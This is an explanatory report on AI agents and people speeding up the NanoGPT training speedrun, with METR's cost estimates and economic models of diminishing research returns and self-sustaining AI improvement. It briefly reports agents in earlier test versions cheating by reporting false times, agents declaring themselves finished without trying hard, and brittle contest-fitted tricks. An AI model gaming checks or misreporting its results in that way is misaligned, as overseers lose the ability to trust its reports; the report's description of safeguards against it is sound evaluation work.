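Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. Companies had built all four agents for this kind of work. The agents contributed gains of about 0.5% to 1.3%, from ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. METR's researcher thought the agents' ideas looked much like a random sample of recent human ones, but four records are too few to show a difference between the two. Nobody has published how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them.

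### The Muon optimizer

The only invention among the first 20 records was Muon, an optimizer. During each training step, the program computes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and the optimizer uses this information to update the weights.

A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does the proposed change to them. Such a change usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so ordinary training mostly follows the strong ones. Muon gives all directions about the same strength. Its name stands for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz": momentum is a running average of recent changes, and Newton–Schulz is a method for evening out the strengths. In its simplest form, the method repeatedly replaces the matrix X with

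1.5 X − 0.5 X Xᵀ X

A direction of strength s then has strength 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds, while a strength of 1 stays the same. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications and additions, which GPUs do very quickly.

Muon contributed at most 1.6× to the speedrun, since that figure covers all inventions. It was probably much more valuable outside the contest, where it was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models. A library upgrade that saves a few seconds on the contest's code may be useless elsewhere. Contest times don't show which of these two kinds of gain produced them.

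Muon also created new things to tune. A later record gained 0.3% by replacing the Newton–Schulz method with Polar Express, and another gained 0.6% by switching to a variant of Muon called NorMuon.

Other speedrun ideas have spread too. In January, Karpathy said that many recent improvements to nanochat, his program for training small chatbots, came from the speedrun's code (quoted in Willison, 2026). With nanochat, he could surpass the full-size GPT-2 of 2019 for about $73, compared with an original cost of around $43,000. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that saving. These results don't show whether ideas from models this small also help the largest ones, and Muon is only one favourable case.

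### What people spend on a 1% gain

To compare agents with people, METR's July 2026 study estimated the cost of human progress on the speedrun in two ways.

The first was to interview two prolific contributors about six of their records:

| Change | Reduction in training time | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing information about each token to the next one | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
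| Polar Express | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| Shrinking weights more selectively | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the amount of text per step during training | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| Paired-head attention | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The effort per 1% improvement varied more than tenfold. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. The inventor of paired-head attention, for instance, tried around 30 ideas over about three days at Christmas, and only that one worked.

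The second estimate came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which used the code and discussion for every record to estimate how long the work would have taken. The result was 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low overall, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

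The study's totals are consistent with this. METR estimated all human work on the contest up to April 2026 at 1,650 hours, or about $250,000, with about $200,000 of that coming after January 2025. The later work cut training time by 57%, equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1% at roughly $2,400 each.

But the figure is uncertain. The language model's estimates agreed poorly with the interviews. It estimated 7 hours for a record that took 40, because the final change was small and the code didn't show the reading and experiments behind it. The correction of 1.58 is based on six records, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.07 to 2.62.

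Most of the omissions understate the human effort behind the records. One contributor estimated that they spent a further 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR didn't count. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out the research that contributors borrowed from papers, and the work of people who tried but never set a record. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students needed dozens of failed experiments to reduce the record by 0.6 seconds. If they had given up one experiment earlier, the contest's history would not have included their work.

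The omission of computing costs matters less. Each of the two contributors spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, mostly using one at a time, and one of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

### Why the cost stayed flat

A 1% gain seemed to take about the same effort as the run time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, although METR had expected the effort to rise as the program got faster. In a standard economic model of research, the effort needed for each 1% gain grows in proportion to A^β, where A is the speed already achieved. If β were 1, doubling the speed would double the effort needed for the next 1%. Because the effort stayed roughly constant while the speed doubled, β is about zero.

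A possible explanation, according to the contributors, is that they were getting better at finding ideas and had built better tools for testing them, even as the remaining ideas got harder to find.

The effort needed for each success may also not be as flat as it appears. A language model that reads only successful changes can't detect a rise in the number of ideas people try per success, for example from 10 to 30. The interviews support the finding, but they come from two people who kept setting records.

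The cost of a 1% gain also changed over the contest. Before January 2025, when entrants were mostly importing known techniques, it was only about $200. METR itself doubts that the later, stable cost would hold over a wider range.

The two big records of 2026, by contrast, cut the time by much more than the earlier pattern would suggest. In METR's data since January 2025, no single record had cut it by more than 8%. Going from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds equals about 178 successive cuts of 1%, which at METR's rate would take 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. That rate measures the hours of work needed for many small changes to one design, so it can't be used to predict when someone will think of a different design or how much time that design will save.

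### What agents found for $10,000

METR then gave six language models the March 2026 record, which took 85.56 seconds, and let each work on it without human help. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for experiments. The agents spent 70–90% of the money on experiments and the rest on running the language models.

In earlier versions of the test, agents had tried to cheat, for example by reporting false times. METR therefore put the clock and the loss calculation in files that the agents couldn't edit, and checked that the model was untrained when the clock started.

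Noise in the measured times was another problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes that have no effect, and measured times vary by 0.3% from run to run. The best of the 100 will typically look about 0.75% faster than the original, so an agent that keeps its best score will report progress where there is none. METR ran every solution reported as an improvement at least 40 more times. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The two newest models had made real improvements of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

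At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought a 4% improvement. The study introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human effort yield the same improvement. Below the horizon the agent achieves more for the same money, and above it people do. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, by which point it had gained about 1.3%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and the range across all six models was $0 to $3,300.

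These horizons depend heavily on the uncertain human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumed cost tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon more than a hundredfold. The gains of 1–1.5% are a firmer result because they don't depend on that assumption. METR thinks its agents wasted a lot of computing, and expects that more careful use would have achieved the same gains with less computing but not made them much larger.

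The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the ten main changes that the two newest models made, and would have accepted seven. Three of those were good optimizations:

- Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave more of it to the final stage, in which the model sees longer texts. This saved 0.6–0.8%.
- GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that loads training data, after noticing in its logs that some steps were slow. This saved 0.4%, and the maintainer called it the "coolest one".
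- GPT-5.5 also averaged the weights of the last layer over several steps before the final test, which saved 0.5%.

The maintainer considered the other four acceptable but less general. They were mostly adjustments to settings, which would be less useful for training other models.

Two of the three rejected changes were brittle tricks. Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end of the schedule and stopped at the first test where the loss reached 3.28. GPT-5.5 stopped updating some of the largest layers once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time on the last few steps. Both tricks depend on an exact target loss set in advance. Ordinary training runs have no such target, because people want the lowest loss they can get for their money. The maintainer thought freezing layers late in training was reasonable in itself, but that GPT-5.5 had fitted it too closely to this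 contest.

The acceptable changes made up about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. That leaves useful gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%, about the size of one ordinary human record.

METR compared agents working alone with people working alone. It didn't test people working with agents, as most AI researchers now do. A person who chose the ideas and left the tuning to an agent might do better than either alone.

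### Agents that already know the answer

METR chose a recent starting point because models may remember improvements from their training data. In earlier test runs, the agents started from a five-minute record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 said it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one. GPT-5.5 didn't mention past records, but several of its changes closely resembled them. When METR asked the models about records after March 2026, none showed knowledge of them, so the gains in the main study were probably real discoveries.

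Memorization also makes an earlier benchmark hard to use with current models. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. It may also get a hint, ranging from pseudocode to a paper-style description. Agents in 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. They often couldn't turn an idea they were given into working code, so coming up with ideas wasn't their only weakness. A model that has memorized the records could now do well on the same tasks without being better at research.

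Karpathy's Autoresearch, released in 2026, gave an agent a less heavily optimized program to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes it as a short loop in which an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model. Karpathy reported that about 700 trials on nanochat produced about 20 useful edits that together cut training time by 11%. About 3% of the trials were useful, and the average useful edit cut training time by a little under 0.6%.

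The 11% gain on nanochat is several times what METR's agents found, although each edit improved performance by about as much as a typical speedrun record. Nanochat had adopted many speedrun ideas, but far fewer people had worked on it directly, so more small improvements probably remained. As with AlgoTune's speedups, the size of the gain depends as much on the baseline as on the agent.

### Newer models on the optimizer track

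The largest public experiments with agents use a separate track of the speedrun, where entrants can change only the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. A new optimizer may make each step slower, so fewer steps don't always mean less training time.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains AI models, describes two weeks of work by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in May. The models did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

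The agents got there by combining and tuning methods that people had published, including several new variants of Muon. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and none of the many ideas the agents proposed improved on the baseline. The agents also made mistakes that a careful researcher would avoid, such as testing a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, so they may have rejected some good optimizers. People intervened about 100 times. Opus kept stopping to ask for instructions, and it discovered one of its most useful methods, Contra-Muon, only because a restart made it look at recent human entries again.

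In August the company tested 18 models in 153 runs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* says that runs lasted up to eight days with eight chips each. They started from 3,290 steps, while the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The best results, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, show how quickly models have improved:

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record |
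|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two best models in METR's study, are well behind Fable 5. Fable 5 also kept improving for longer, closing 41% of the gap on the first day and another 41% over the following week or so. These results and Claude Mythos 5.1's strong result on METR's limited-budget speedrun mean that the horizons from July are almost certainly too low for current models.

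It is hard to say how much too low it is. Fable 5's reduction from 3,290 to 2,726 steps equals about 19 successive cuts of 1%. At METR's rate of $2,500 per cut, people would have spent about $47,000 to make the same progress. But the optimizer track was only a few months old, and early improvements on the main track had cost people about $200 each. At that rate, the same progress would have cost about $3,700. People had also shown that 2,600 steps were possible, whereas METR's agents started close to the best known program.

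The coding tool a model uses also matters. Kimi K3 needed 2,974 steps with its developer's tool and 2,930 with Prime Intellect's. According to *Prime Agent* (2026), Prime Intellect's tool led models to run more small experiments outside the training program, such as testing an optimizer on made-up data before starting a full run.

The newer results give less reason to revise the finding that agents mostly recombine known methods. *Athanor* (2026) reports an October experiment on a different task, in which four agents turned a raw language model into a useful assistant. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, they raised its average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the score of the developer's own released version. They combined known methods and fixed problems that their measurements revealed. Once the agents could run experiments smoothly, the clearest remaining limit was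 the lack of diversity in their ideas.

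## Why returns to search diminish, and what renews them

The agents in that October experiment could run as many tests as their budget allowed, but they ran short of different ideas. Other searches slowed because little was left to find, or because the gains from further trials no longer justified running them. The table compares the main cases.

| Case and objective | Baseline | Gain | Effort | Room left | What reopened the search |
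|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superoptimizer: faster complete programs | GCC | 1–5% | One exhaustive search, in advance | Almost none in the short sequences it covered | Random search over longer sequences |
| ATLAS: faster matrix multiplication | Processor makers' libraries | Often about equal | 1–2 hours per machine instead of months | 1.11–1.67× | New processors |
| Compilers: faster programs | Unoptimized code | 3.3× (integer), 8.1× (numerical) | 45 years of research | Unknown | New instructions, learned rules |
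| Algorithms: fewer operations on a million inputs | Best earlier algorithm | Median 15% a year | Decades of research | None for some problems, unknown for others | New ideas |
| Attention kernels: larger share of peak speed | FlashAttention in 2022 | From 40% to 79% | Four years, mostly of expert work | At most 1.27× | Each new chip |
| AlphaEvolve: faster kernel for Gemini | Experts' tile-size rule | 1.23× | Days instead of weeks or months | At most 4.4% of training time | – |
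| Autoresearch: faster training of nanochat | Karpathy's program | 11% | About 700 trials in two days | Unknown | – |
| NanoGPT speedrun, people | Program of May 2024 | 33× by April 2026 | About 1,650 hours | At least 12× | Muon, a lookup table |
| NanoGPT speedrun, agents alone | Record of March 2026 | 1–1.5% | Up to $10,000 per agent | At least 12× | Probably newer models |

In nearly every case the early improvements were the easiest, and the size of the gain depended heavily on the baseline. The cases differ most in how much improvement was still possible when progress slowed. An attention kernel at 79% of peak speed is close to its limit, but searchers can also run out of ideas while large improvements remain. METR's agents stalled after improving the March NanoGPT record by 1–1.5%, and by the end of October people had made the same program almost 13 times as fast.

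### Search as repeated draws

Economists have a simple model of this kind of search, which comes from work on sugarcane. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats each experiment as a random draw from a distribution of possible results. The researcher keeps only the best result so far.

A breeding station in Barbados had worked this way since 1880, growing seedlings from random crossings and keeping the best. It released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began choosing parent plants for the traits it wanted, and it produced 14 commercial varieties in ten years. The new program needed about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five varieties and 2,700 for each of the next nine, while the old program needed 13,000 per variety over the same decade. Returns fell within each program and rose again when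 the station found a better way to choose what to test.

How fast returns fall depends on the distribution of results, especially on how common very good ones are. The table shows the expected best result after different numbers of draws.

| Draws | Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Normal (standard deviations above average) | Exponential (average of 1) | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
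| 10 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

In the first column, results have a maximum, and the best draw approaches it as trials increase. A normal distribution has no maximum, but each tenfold increase in trials adds less: 1.5 standard deviations, then 1.0, then 0.7. With an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase eventually adds the same amount, about 2.3 times the average draw. Evenson and Kislev used this case because the expected best of n draws has a simple formula, the average draw times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In the last column, the share of draws above x is 1/x², so very large results are rare but not negligible. Each tenfold increase in trials then multiplies the best result by about 3.2.

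Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, derives the general rule behind these columns. After K independent draws, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The 101st draw has about a 1% chance of setting a record, and the 1,001st about 0.1%. The distribution determines only how large the new record is likely to be.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a similar model to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. If breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances, keeping growth steady can take ever more researchers.

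### When a search is worth stopping

A search usually ends because the next trial costs more than it is likely to bring in. With an exponential distribution whose average is m, and a best result so far of y, one more draw improves the best result by an average of

m × e^(−y/m)

Suppose candidate programs are 1% faster than the original on average, and each 1% speedup is worth $1 million to a company. When the best program so far is 5% faster, another trial has an expected gain of 0.0067%, worth about $6,700. The company should run that trial if it costs $1,000 but not if it costs $10,000.

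The search is worth continuing until the program is about 4.6% faster at $10,000 per trial, or 11.5% faster at $10 per trial. So a thousandfold fall in cost, like the one Luu estimated for some optimization work, raises the final gain by 6.9 percentage points in this example. The company also runs about a thousand times as many trials, so its total spending hardly changes.

This is why Evenson and Kislev call exhaustion an economic phenomenon, and note that cheaper research can restart an abandoned search. A larger payoff can do the same. It is worthwhile for Google to look for a 0.23% improvement in its search engine's code because it runs that code on so many machines.

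### Which pattern fits which case

The first column fits kernels best, because no number of trials can make a kernel run faster than the hardware allows. Superoptimizers that search every short instruction sequence are an extreme case, since once they find the best one, more searching can't improve on it.

The normal distribution describes measurement noise well, and it accounts for the false gains that METR had to filter out on NanoGPT. The best of 100 useless changes typically looks 2.5 standard deviations better than the original, and the best of 1,000 looks 3.2 standard deviations better.

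Progress in algorithms looks more like the last column, with decades of no improvement followed by a thousandfold gain. The record of 28 October, in which a lookup table cut NanoGPT's training time by 83%, also fits that pattern. When results have a heavy tail, a long series of small gains does not reliably indicate what a search can still find.

The hardware limit doesn't cap NanoGPT the way it caps a kernel, because the program can reach the same loss with less computation. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* had two AI models estimate how much arithmetic each record-holding program did in training. It found that the arithmetic fell about as fast as the training time, and that other improvements, such as better use of the chip, played a relatively minor role.

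These matches are rough, since hardly anyone publishes the failed attempts needed to estimate a distribution. Independent draws are also the wrong model for agents that edit programs. 700 independent draws should produce about seven records (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/700 = 7.1), but Karpathy's agent found about 20 useful edits in 700 trials on nanochat, and their gains added up.

The difference is that each trial changed the best program so far instead of creating a new one from scratch. If every edit had the same chance of making the current program 1% faster, the program's speed would grow exponentially with the number of trials, and returns wouldn't diminish. So returns to this kind of search diminish only if good edits become rarer or yield smaller speedups as the program improves.

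### The research equation

Economists describe how quickly that happens with β, the number that METR (2026) estimated for the speedrun. The equation behind it is

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for NanoGPT is training speed, and R is the amount of research per year. If β is 1, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount of speed each year, so percentage growth keeps falling. If β is 0, the same number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year, forever.

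METR's near-zero estimate of β covers a single halving of training time, which took about 1,100 hours of work at 16 hours per 1%. The value of β has little effect on how long the next few improvements take, but a large effect later on. Five further halvings would take 5,500 hours if β is 0 and about 68,000 if β is 1.

A β of zero would also mean that ideas never get harder to find. If AI then doubled effective research, progress would be permanently twice as fast. With a positive β, the speed of progress would double at first, then fall as the program improved, unless research kept growing.

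But one doubling of speed is weak evidence that β is zero. The contributors' growing skill could also hide a higher β. If an hour of their time had become 1.5 times as productive by the end, the true β would be about 0.6, because 2^0.6 is about 1.5.

The estimate also depends on the period. A 1% gain took more than ten times as much work after January 2025 as before, while the typical speed was about six times as high. A naive comparison of the two periods gives a β of about 1.4, which is almost certainly too high because early entrants mostly borrowed their techniques. METR estimates that, across the whole contest, a borrowed change took about 2 hours of work per 1% gain and an invented one took about eight times as much.

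Neither estimate covers a change like the October lookup table. In a comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one reader recalled the impression that the contest was saturated after the first 15-fold speedup. The total speedup has since reached about 27-fold.

### The apple-picking model

The research equation also can't distinguish a program that people have optimized from an equally fast one that agents have optimized, because it describes the state of a program only by its speed. Cunningham and Shetty argue that this distinction matters because agents can find only some of the improvements that people can.

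They compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree, while agents are robots that pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

share of apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates per dollar at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

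If agents are much cheaper, a laboratory should start with them and switch to people when a dollar spent on either brings the same return. The switching point follows in three steps:

1. An extra dollar spent on agents picks λ·r_A·e^(−r_A·x_A) apples, leaving out the factor e^(−r_H·x_H), which also appears in the figure for people.
2. An extra dollar spent on people picks r_H·(λ·e^(−r_A·x_A) + 1 − λ) apples, since people search the whole tree.
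3. Setting the two equal and solving for x_A gives

x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln( λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H) )

Suppose agents can reach half the apples (λ = 0.5) and pick five times as fast per dollar as people (r_A = 5r_H). The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.5 × 4 / 0.5 = 4, so the laboratory should switch from agents to people when spending on agents reaches x_A = ln 4 / r_A. By then the agents have picked three quarters of the apples they can reach, or 37.5% of all the apples.

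Suppose $100,000 of human work would pick 63% of the apples (an r_H of 1 per $100,000). The laboratory should then spend about $27,700 on agents before switching back to human work. People would have needed $47,000 to pick as many apples, so the agents save $19,300. This puts a laboratory that spends $100,000 a year about ten weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead stops growing after the switch, but the laboratory keeps it.

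The expenditure horizon in this example is about $66,000, more than twice the budget at which the laboratory should switch from agents to people. People would have found more with the last $38,000 of that $66,000 than the agents did.

A second agent of the same kind doesn't help, because it looks for the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that two agents may not be as good as two people, even if one agent is as good as one person working for a week. In one place they estimate that the best agents in March 2026 were worth about a week of professional work, and in another about a month, so the estimate is very loose.

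### One jump or many

In the older models that Cunningham and Shetty discuss, AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or replaces them. Both kinds of model imply a lasting acceleration. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead brings a one-time jump, and then progress returns to its previous rate.

However, a series of jumps can be hard to tell from a lasting acceleration. In the example above, suppose a new agent can reach 70% of the original apples instead of 50%. About half of the remaining apples are again within reach, and the new agent brings another jump by doing the equivalent of about $51,000 of human work for about $29,000. If agents kept improving this quickly, and each arrived just as the last one's returns ran out, the laboratory would progress about 1.7 times as fast as with people alone.

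Cunningham and Shetty similarly expect progress to look smooth because companies release new models and tools so often. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI's published results on how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. The models' loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster period covers less than ten months, which is too short to show whether the rate of progress has changed for good or a few large improvements arrived close together. More computing power could also have contributed.

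### Do the agents' results fit?

The apple-picking model implies that an agent's progress should flatten as its budget grows. METR describes its newer agents' progress on NanoGPT as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars, meaning that each doubling of spending added about the same speedup. In the same study, METR also calls that progress L-shaped, with a fast start followed by a plateau.

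These descriptions can be reconciled. In the apple-picking model, successive doublings of search effort might find 13%, 21%, 25%, 19% and then 6% of the apples within reach. The middle three gains are roughly equal, so they look almost log-linear, even though the plateau begins at the next doubling.

For two agents, the gains implied by METR's expenditure horizons fit a plateau better than a log-linear curve. An agent's percentage gain at its horizon equals the horizon divided by what a 1% gain is assumed to cost humans, so each assumed cost gives one point on the agent's curve. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.16% after spending $160, 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400, so the last two doublings of its budget added almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.12% at $120 to 1.3% at $3,300, and finished at about 1.5%.

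The changes the agents tried also suggest that their search was narrow. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, most of which combined different values of the same few settings. Opus 4.8 tested dozens more settings after its last useful change. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Newer agents have kept improving their results for longer. In Prime Intellect's experiments on the optimizer track, Claude Fable 5's daily gains fell by almost 90% after the first day, but its results hadn't clearly plateaued.

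Those experiments also support treating speed and reach as separate abilities. After one day, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3, with 3,100 steps against 3,125. Over about the next two and a half days, Sol Pro removed another 42 steps, while Kimi K3 removed 195. These are single best runs with different coding tools, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

Progress can also plateau because the agents don't persist. METR had to prompt its agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished without having tried very hard. In Prime Intellect's experiment in May, the agents at first overlooked an instruction to keep improving on each new record, and Prime Intellect says that pointing this out to them mattered a lot. Part of what looks like a limit on what agents can find may therefore be poor persistence, which a better tool or prompt can fix.

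### Where the apples aren't like apples

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful, and they don't all err in the same direction.

Returns to search can diminish even without a sharp boundary between reachable and unreachable improvements. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that returns to research should often be roughly logarithmic when problems differ widely in difficulty. If as many problems take between one and two hours as between two and four, or between four and eight, each doubling of effort solves the same number of additional problems. An agent facing such problems could always solve more with a larger budget, but it would gain little, because going from $10,000 to $10 million is only about ten doublings.

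The apples in the model are also all the same size, and picking one never causes another to grow. Neither is true of the speedrun. Muon was much more valuable than most other changes, and it created new things to tune, including some that agents can handle. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries give agents more improvements to find, but leave this out for simplicity. The model therefore understates what agents can contribute at a laboratory where people keep having new ideas.

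They also leave out people who use agents as assistants. An agent that can't think of a new kind of attention can still help someone test 30 ideas for one. This help multiplies human productivity, so it can bring a lasting acceleration even if agents alone can't. However, the model is too optimistic in treating progress as a result of thinking alone. Real agents also need chips for their experiments, which made up most of the cost on NanoGPT.

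Nobody can measure λ in advance, so anyone can explain a stalled search afterward by saying that the remaining improvements were out of the agent's reach. The model can be tested only by having a second agent start from the first one's result. It predicts that an agent of similar ability will find little and that a stronger one will find more.

### What renews returns

New chips are the most predictable source of new returns to search. FlashAttention-2 reached 73% of peak speed on one chip but only 34% on the next, which left engineers a possible speedup of almost three times to look for. An agent that can adapt kernels overnight would be valuable with each new chip. But the gain mostly lets a laboratory use speed it has already paid for, and it is lost when the next chip arrives.

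New designs change the problem being optimized. FlashAttention cut the memory traffic that had limited attention, Muon changed how a model learns from each step, and the October lookup table did part of the network's work. All three let a program do something that tuning the old version could not have achieved. In Evenson and Kislev's terms, they are basic research, which gives applied researchers a better distribution to draw from.

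In their model, if basic research improves the distribution at a constant rate, technology in use eventually improves at that same rate, no matter how many trials the applied researchers run. More trials only keep practice closer to the best that current knowledge allows. For example, if basic research adds 5% a year, doubling the number of trials might raise the level of technology by a few percent, after which growth returns to 5%. The model assumes that basic research proceeds independently of applied research, which isn't quite true, since contestants invented Muon while trying to win a race.

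A larger search space can help even when the basic design stays the same, as it did in AlphaEvolve's work on code layout. Jones shows that if every idea is a combination of ingredients, 20 ingredients allow about a million combinations, and each new ingredient doubles the number. Each new ingredient would then raise the best result by the same amount, even with an exponential distribution, where good results are rare.

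A larger search space renews returns only if the searcher can tell roughly where to look, because testing candidates takes work. The economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most combinations would be like chicken ice cream. In Jones's model, adding an ingredient also reveals the value of every combination that contains it. But a superoptimizer must test programs one by one, which is why its search spaces grew so much faster than its results.

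Stronger models seem to be gaining that ability. On the optimizer track, with the same coding tool and about three days each, Claude Opus 5 removed about a third more steps than Claude Opus 4.8. Mathematics provides a more dramatic example. In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of a well-known collection of problems, with some six hundred left. He thought the next big advance in models might allow AI to solve a few more. Six months later, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

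### When improvement sustains itself

If agents pick apples in AI research, the apples can also make the next agents taller. Cunningham and Shetty add this to their model by letting the reach of each generation depend on all the improvements found so far:

next generation's reach = b × (share of apples picked − a minimum)

The minimum is the progress people had to make before the first useful agents existed. The number b measures how much additional reach each improvement brings. (They call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the research equation.)

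Suppose that a new agent reaches slightly higher than the last one. The number of new apples it finds depends on f(λ), which is how densely apples grow at that height. Those apples raise the next agent's reach by b·f(λ) times the original increase. Without human help, improvement therefore sustains itself only if

b × f(λ) > 1

If the product is 0.8, an initial increase of 2 percentage points leads to further increases of 1.6, 1.3 and so on, which bring the total, including the first increase, to 10 points. If the product is 1.25, each increase is larger than the last, and after ten generations the total is about 67 points.

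Cunningham and Shetty present this as a proof of concept, and nobody has good estimates of b or f. The density can also change with height, so improvement could feed on itself for a few generations and then stop at a sparse part of the tree. They also give a version of the condition that is easier to measure. For improvement to feed on itself, a doubling of agents' time horizon (the length of task they can complete) has to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation.

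The condition looks hard to meet through program optimization alone. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. For such savings to keep the process going, this one would have to make the next Gemini good enough at optimization to find a further saving of more than 1% that the current version could not find. But a 1% increase in effective compute makes a model only very slightly better at anything.

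## How faster programs translate into faster AI research

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving came from a single kernel. If agents sped up all of a laboratory's AI code at once, effective compute would rise much more. Comparing that rise with the usual rate of progress shows how many months ahead the laboratory would be.

### How many months a faster program is worth

If a laboratory's programs run at 40% of the hardware limit and agents raise this to 80%, effective compute doubles. Better algorithms also raise it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that each year a laboratory needs a third of the computation to reach the same performance, the doubling is worth

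log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

of algorithmic progress. The laboratory can get this gain only once, because no program can run at 160% of the limit.

Estimates of the yearly rate differ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, which would make the doubling worth 11 months. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) uses a rate equal to threefold a year. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) assumes fourfold, which would make the doubling worth 6 months.

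Laboratories also keep buying more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year from all causes. At that rate, the doubling equals only 3.6 months of growth.

Laboratories don't publish what share of the hardware limit their code reaches across everything they run, so the starting points in this table are assumptions, guided by the available figures for training runs and attention kernels. For programs limited by memory, the share is the fraction of memory bandwidth they use.

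| Case | Assumption about today's code | Share of limit | Gain | Months of algorithmic progress (3× a year) | Months of all progress (10× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Experts have tuned nearly everything | 60% to 75% | 1.25× | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Middle | Large runs lose much time to communication and failures | 40% to 70% | 1.75× | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| High | Much of the code has had little tuning | 25% to 75% | 3× | 12 | 5.7 |

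The low and middle cases seem more likely for a leading laboratory's main training runs. The high case might apply to its smaller experiments, which researchers have less reason to tune.

All three cases assume that the speedup applies to the whole workload. If agents doubled the speed of only half of it, the overall gain would be 1.33× by Amdahl's law, worth about three months of algorithmic progress. The growth rates come mostly from before 2026. If progress is now twice as fast as it was then, as METR found at Anthropic, every number of months in the table should be halved.

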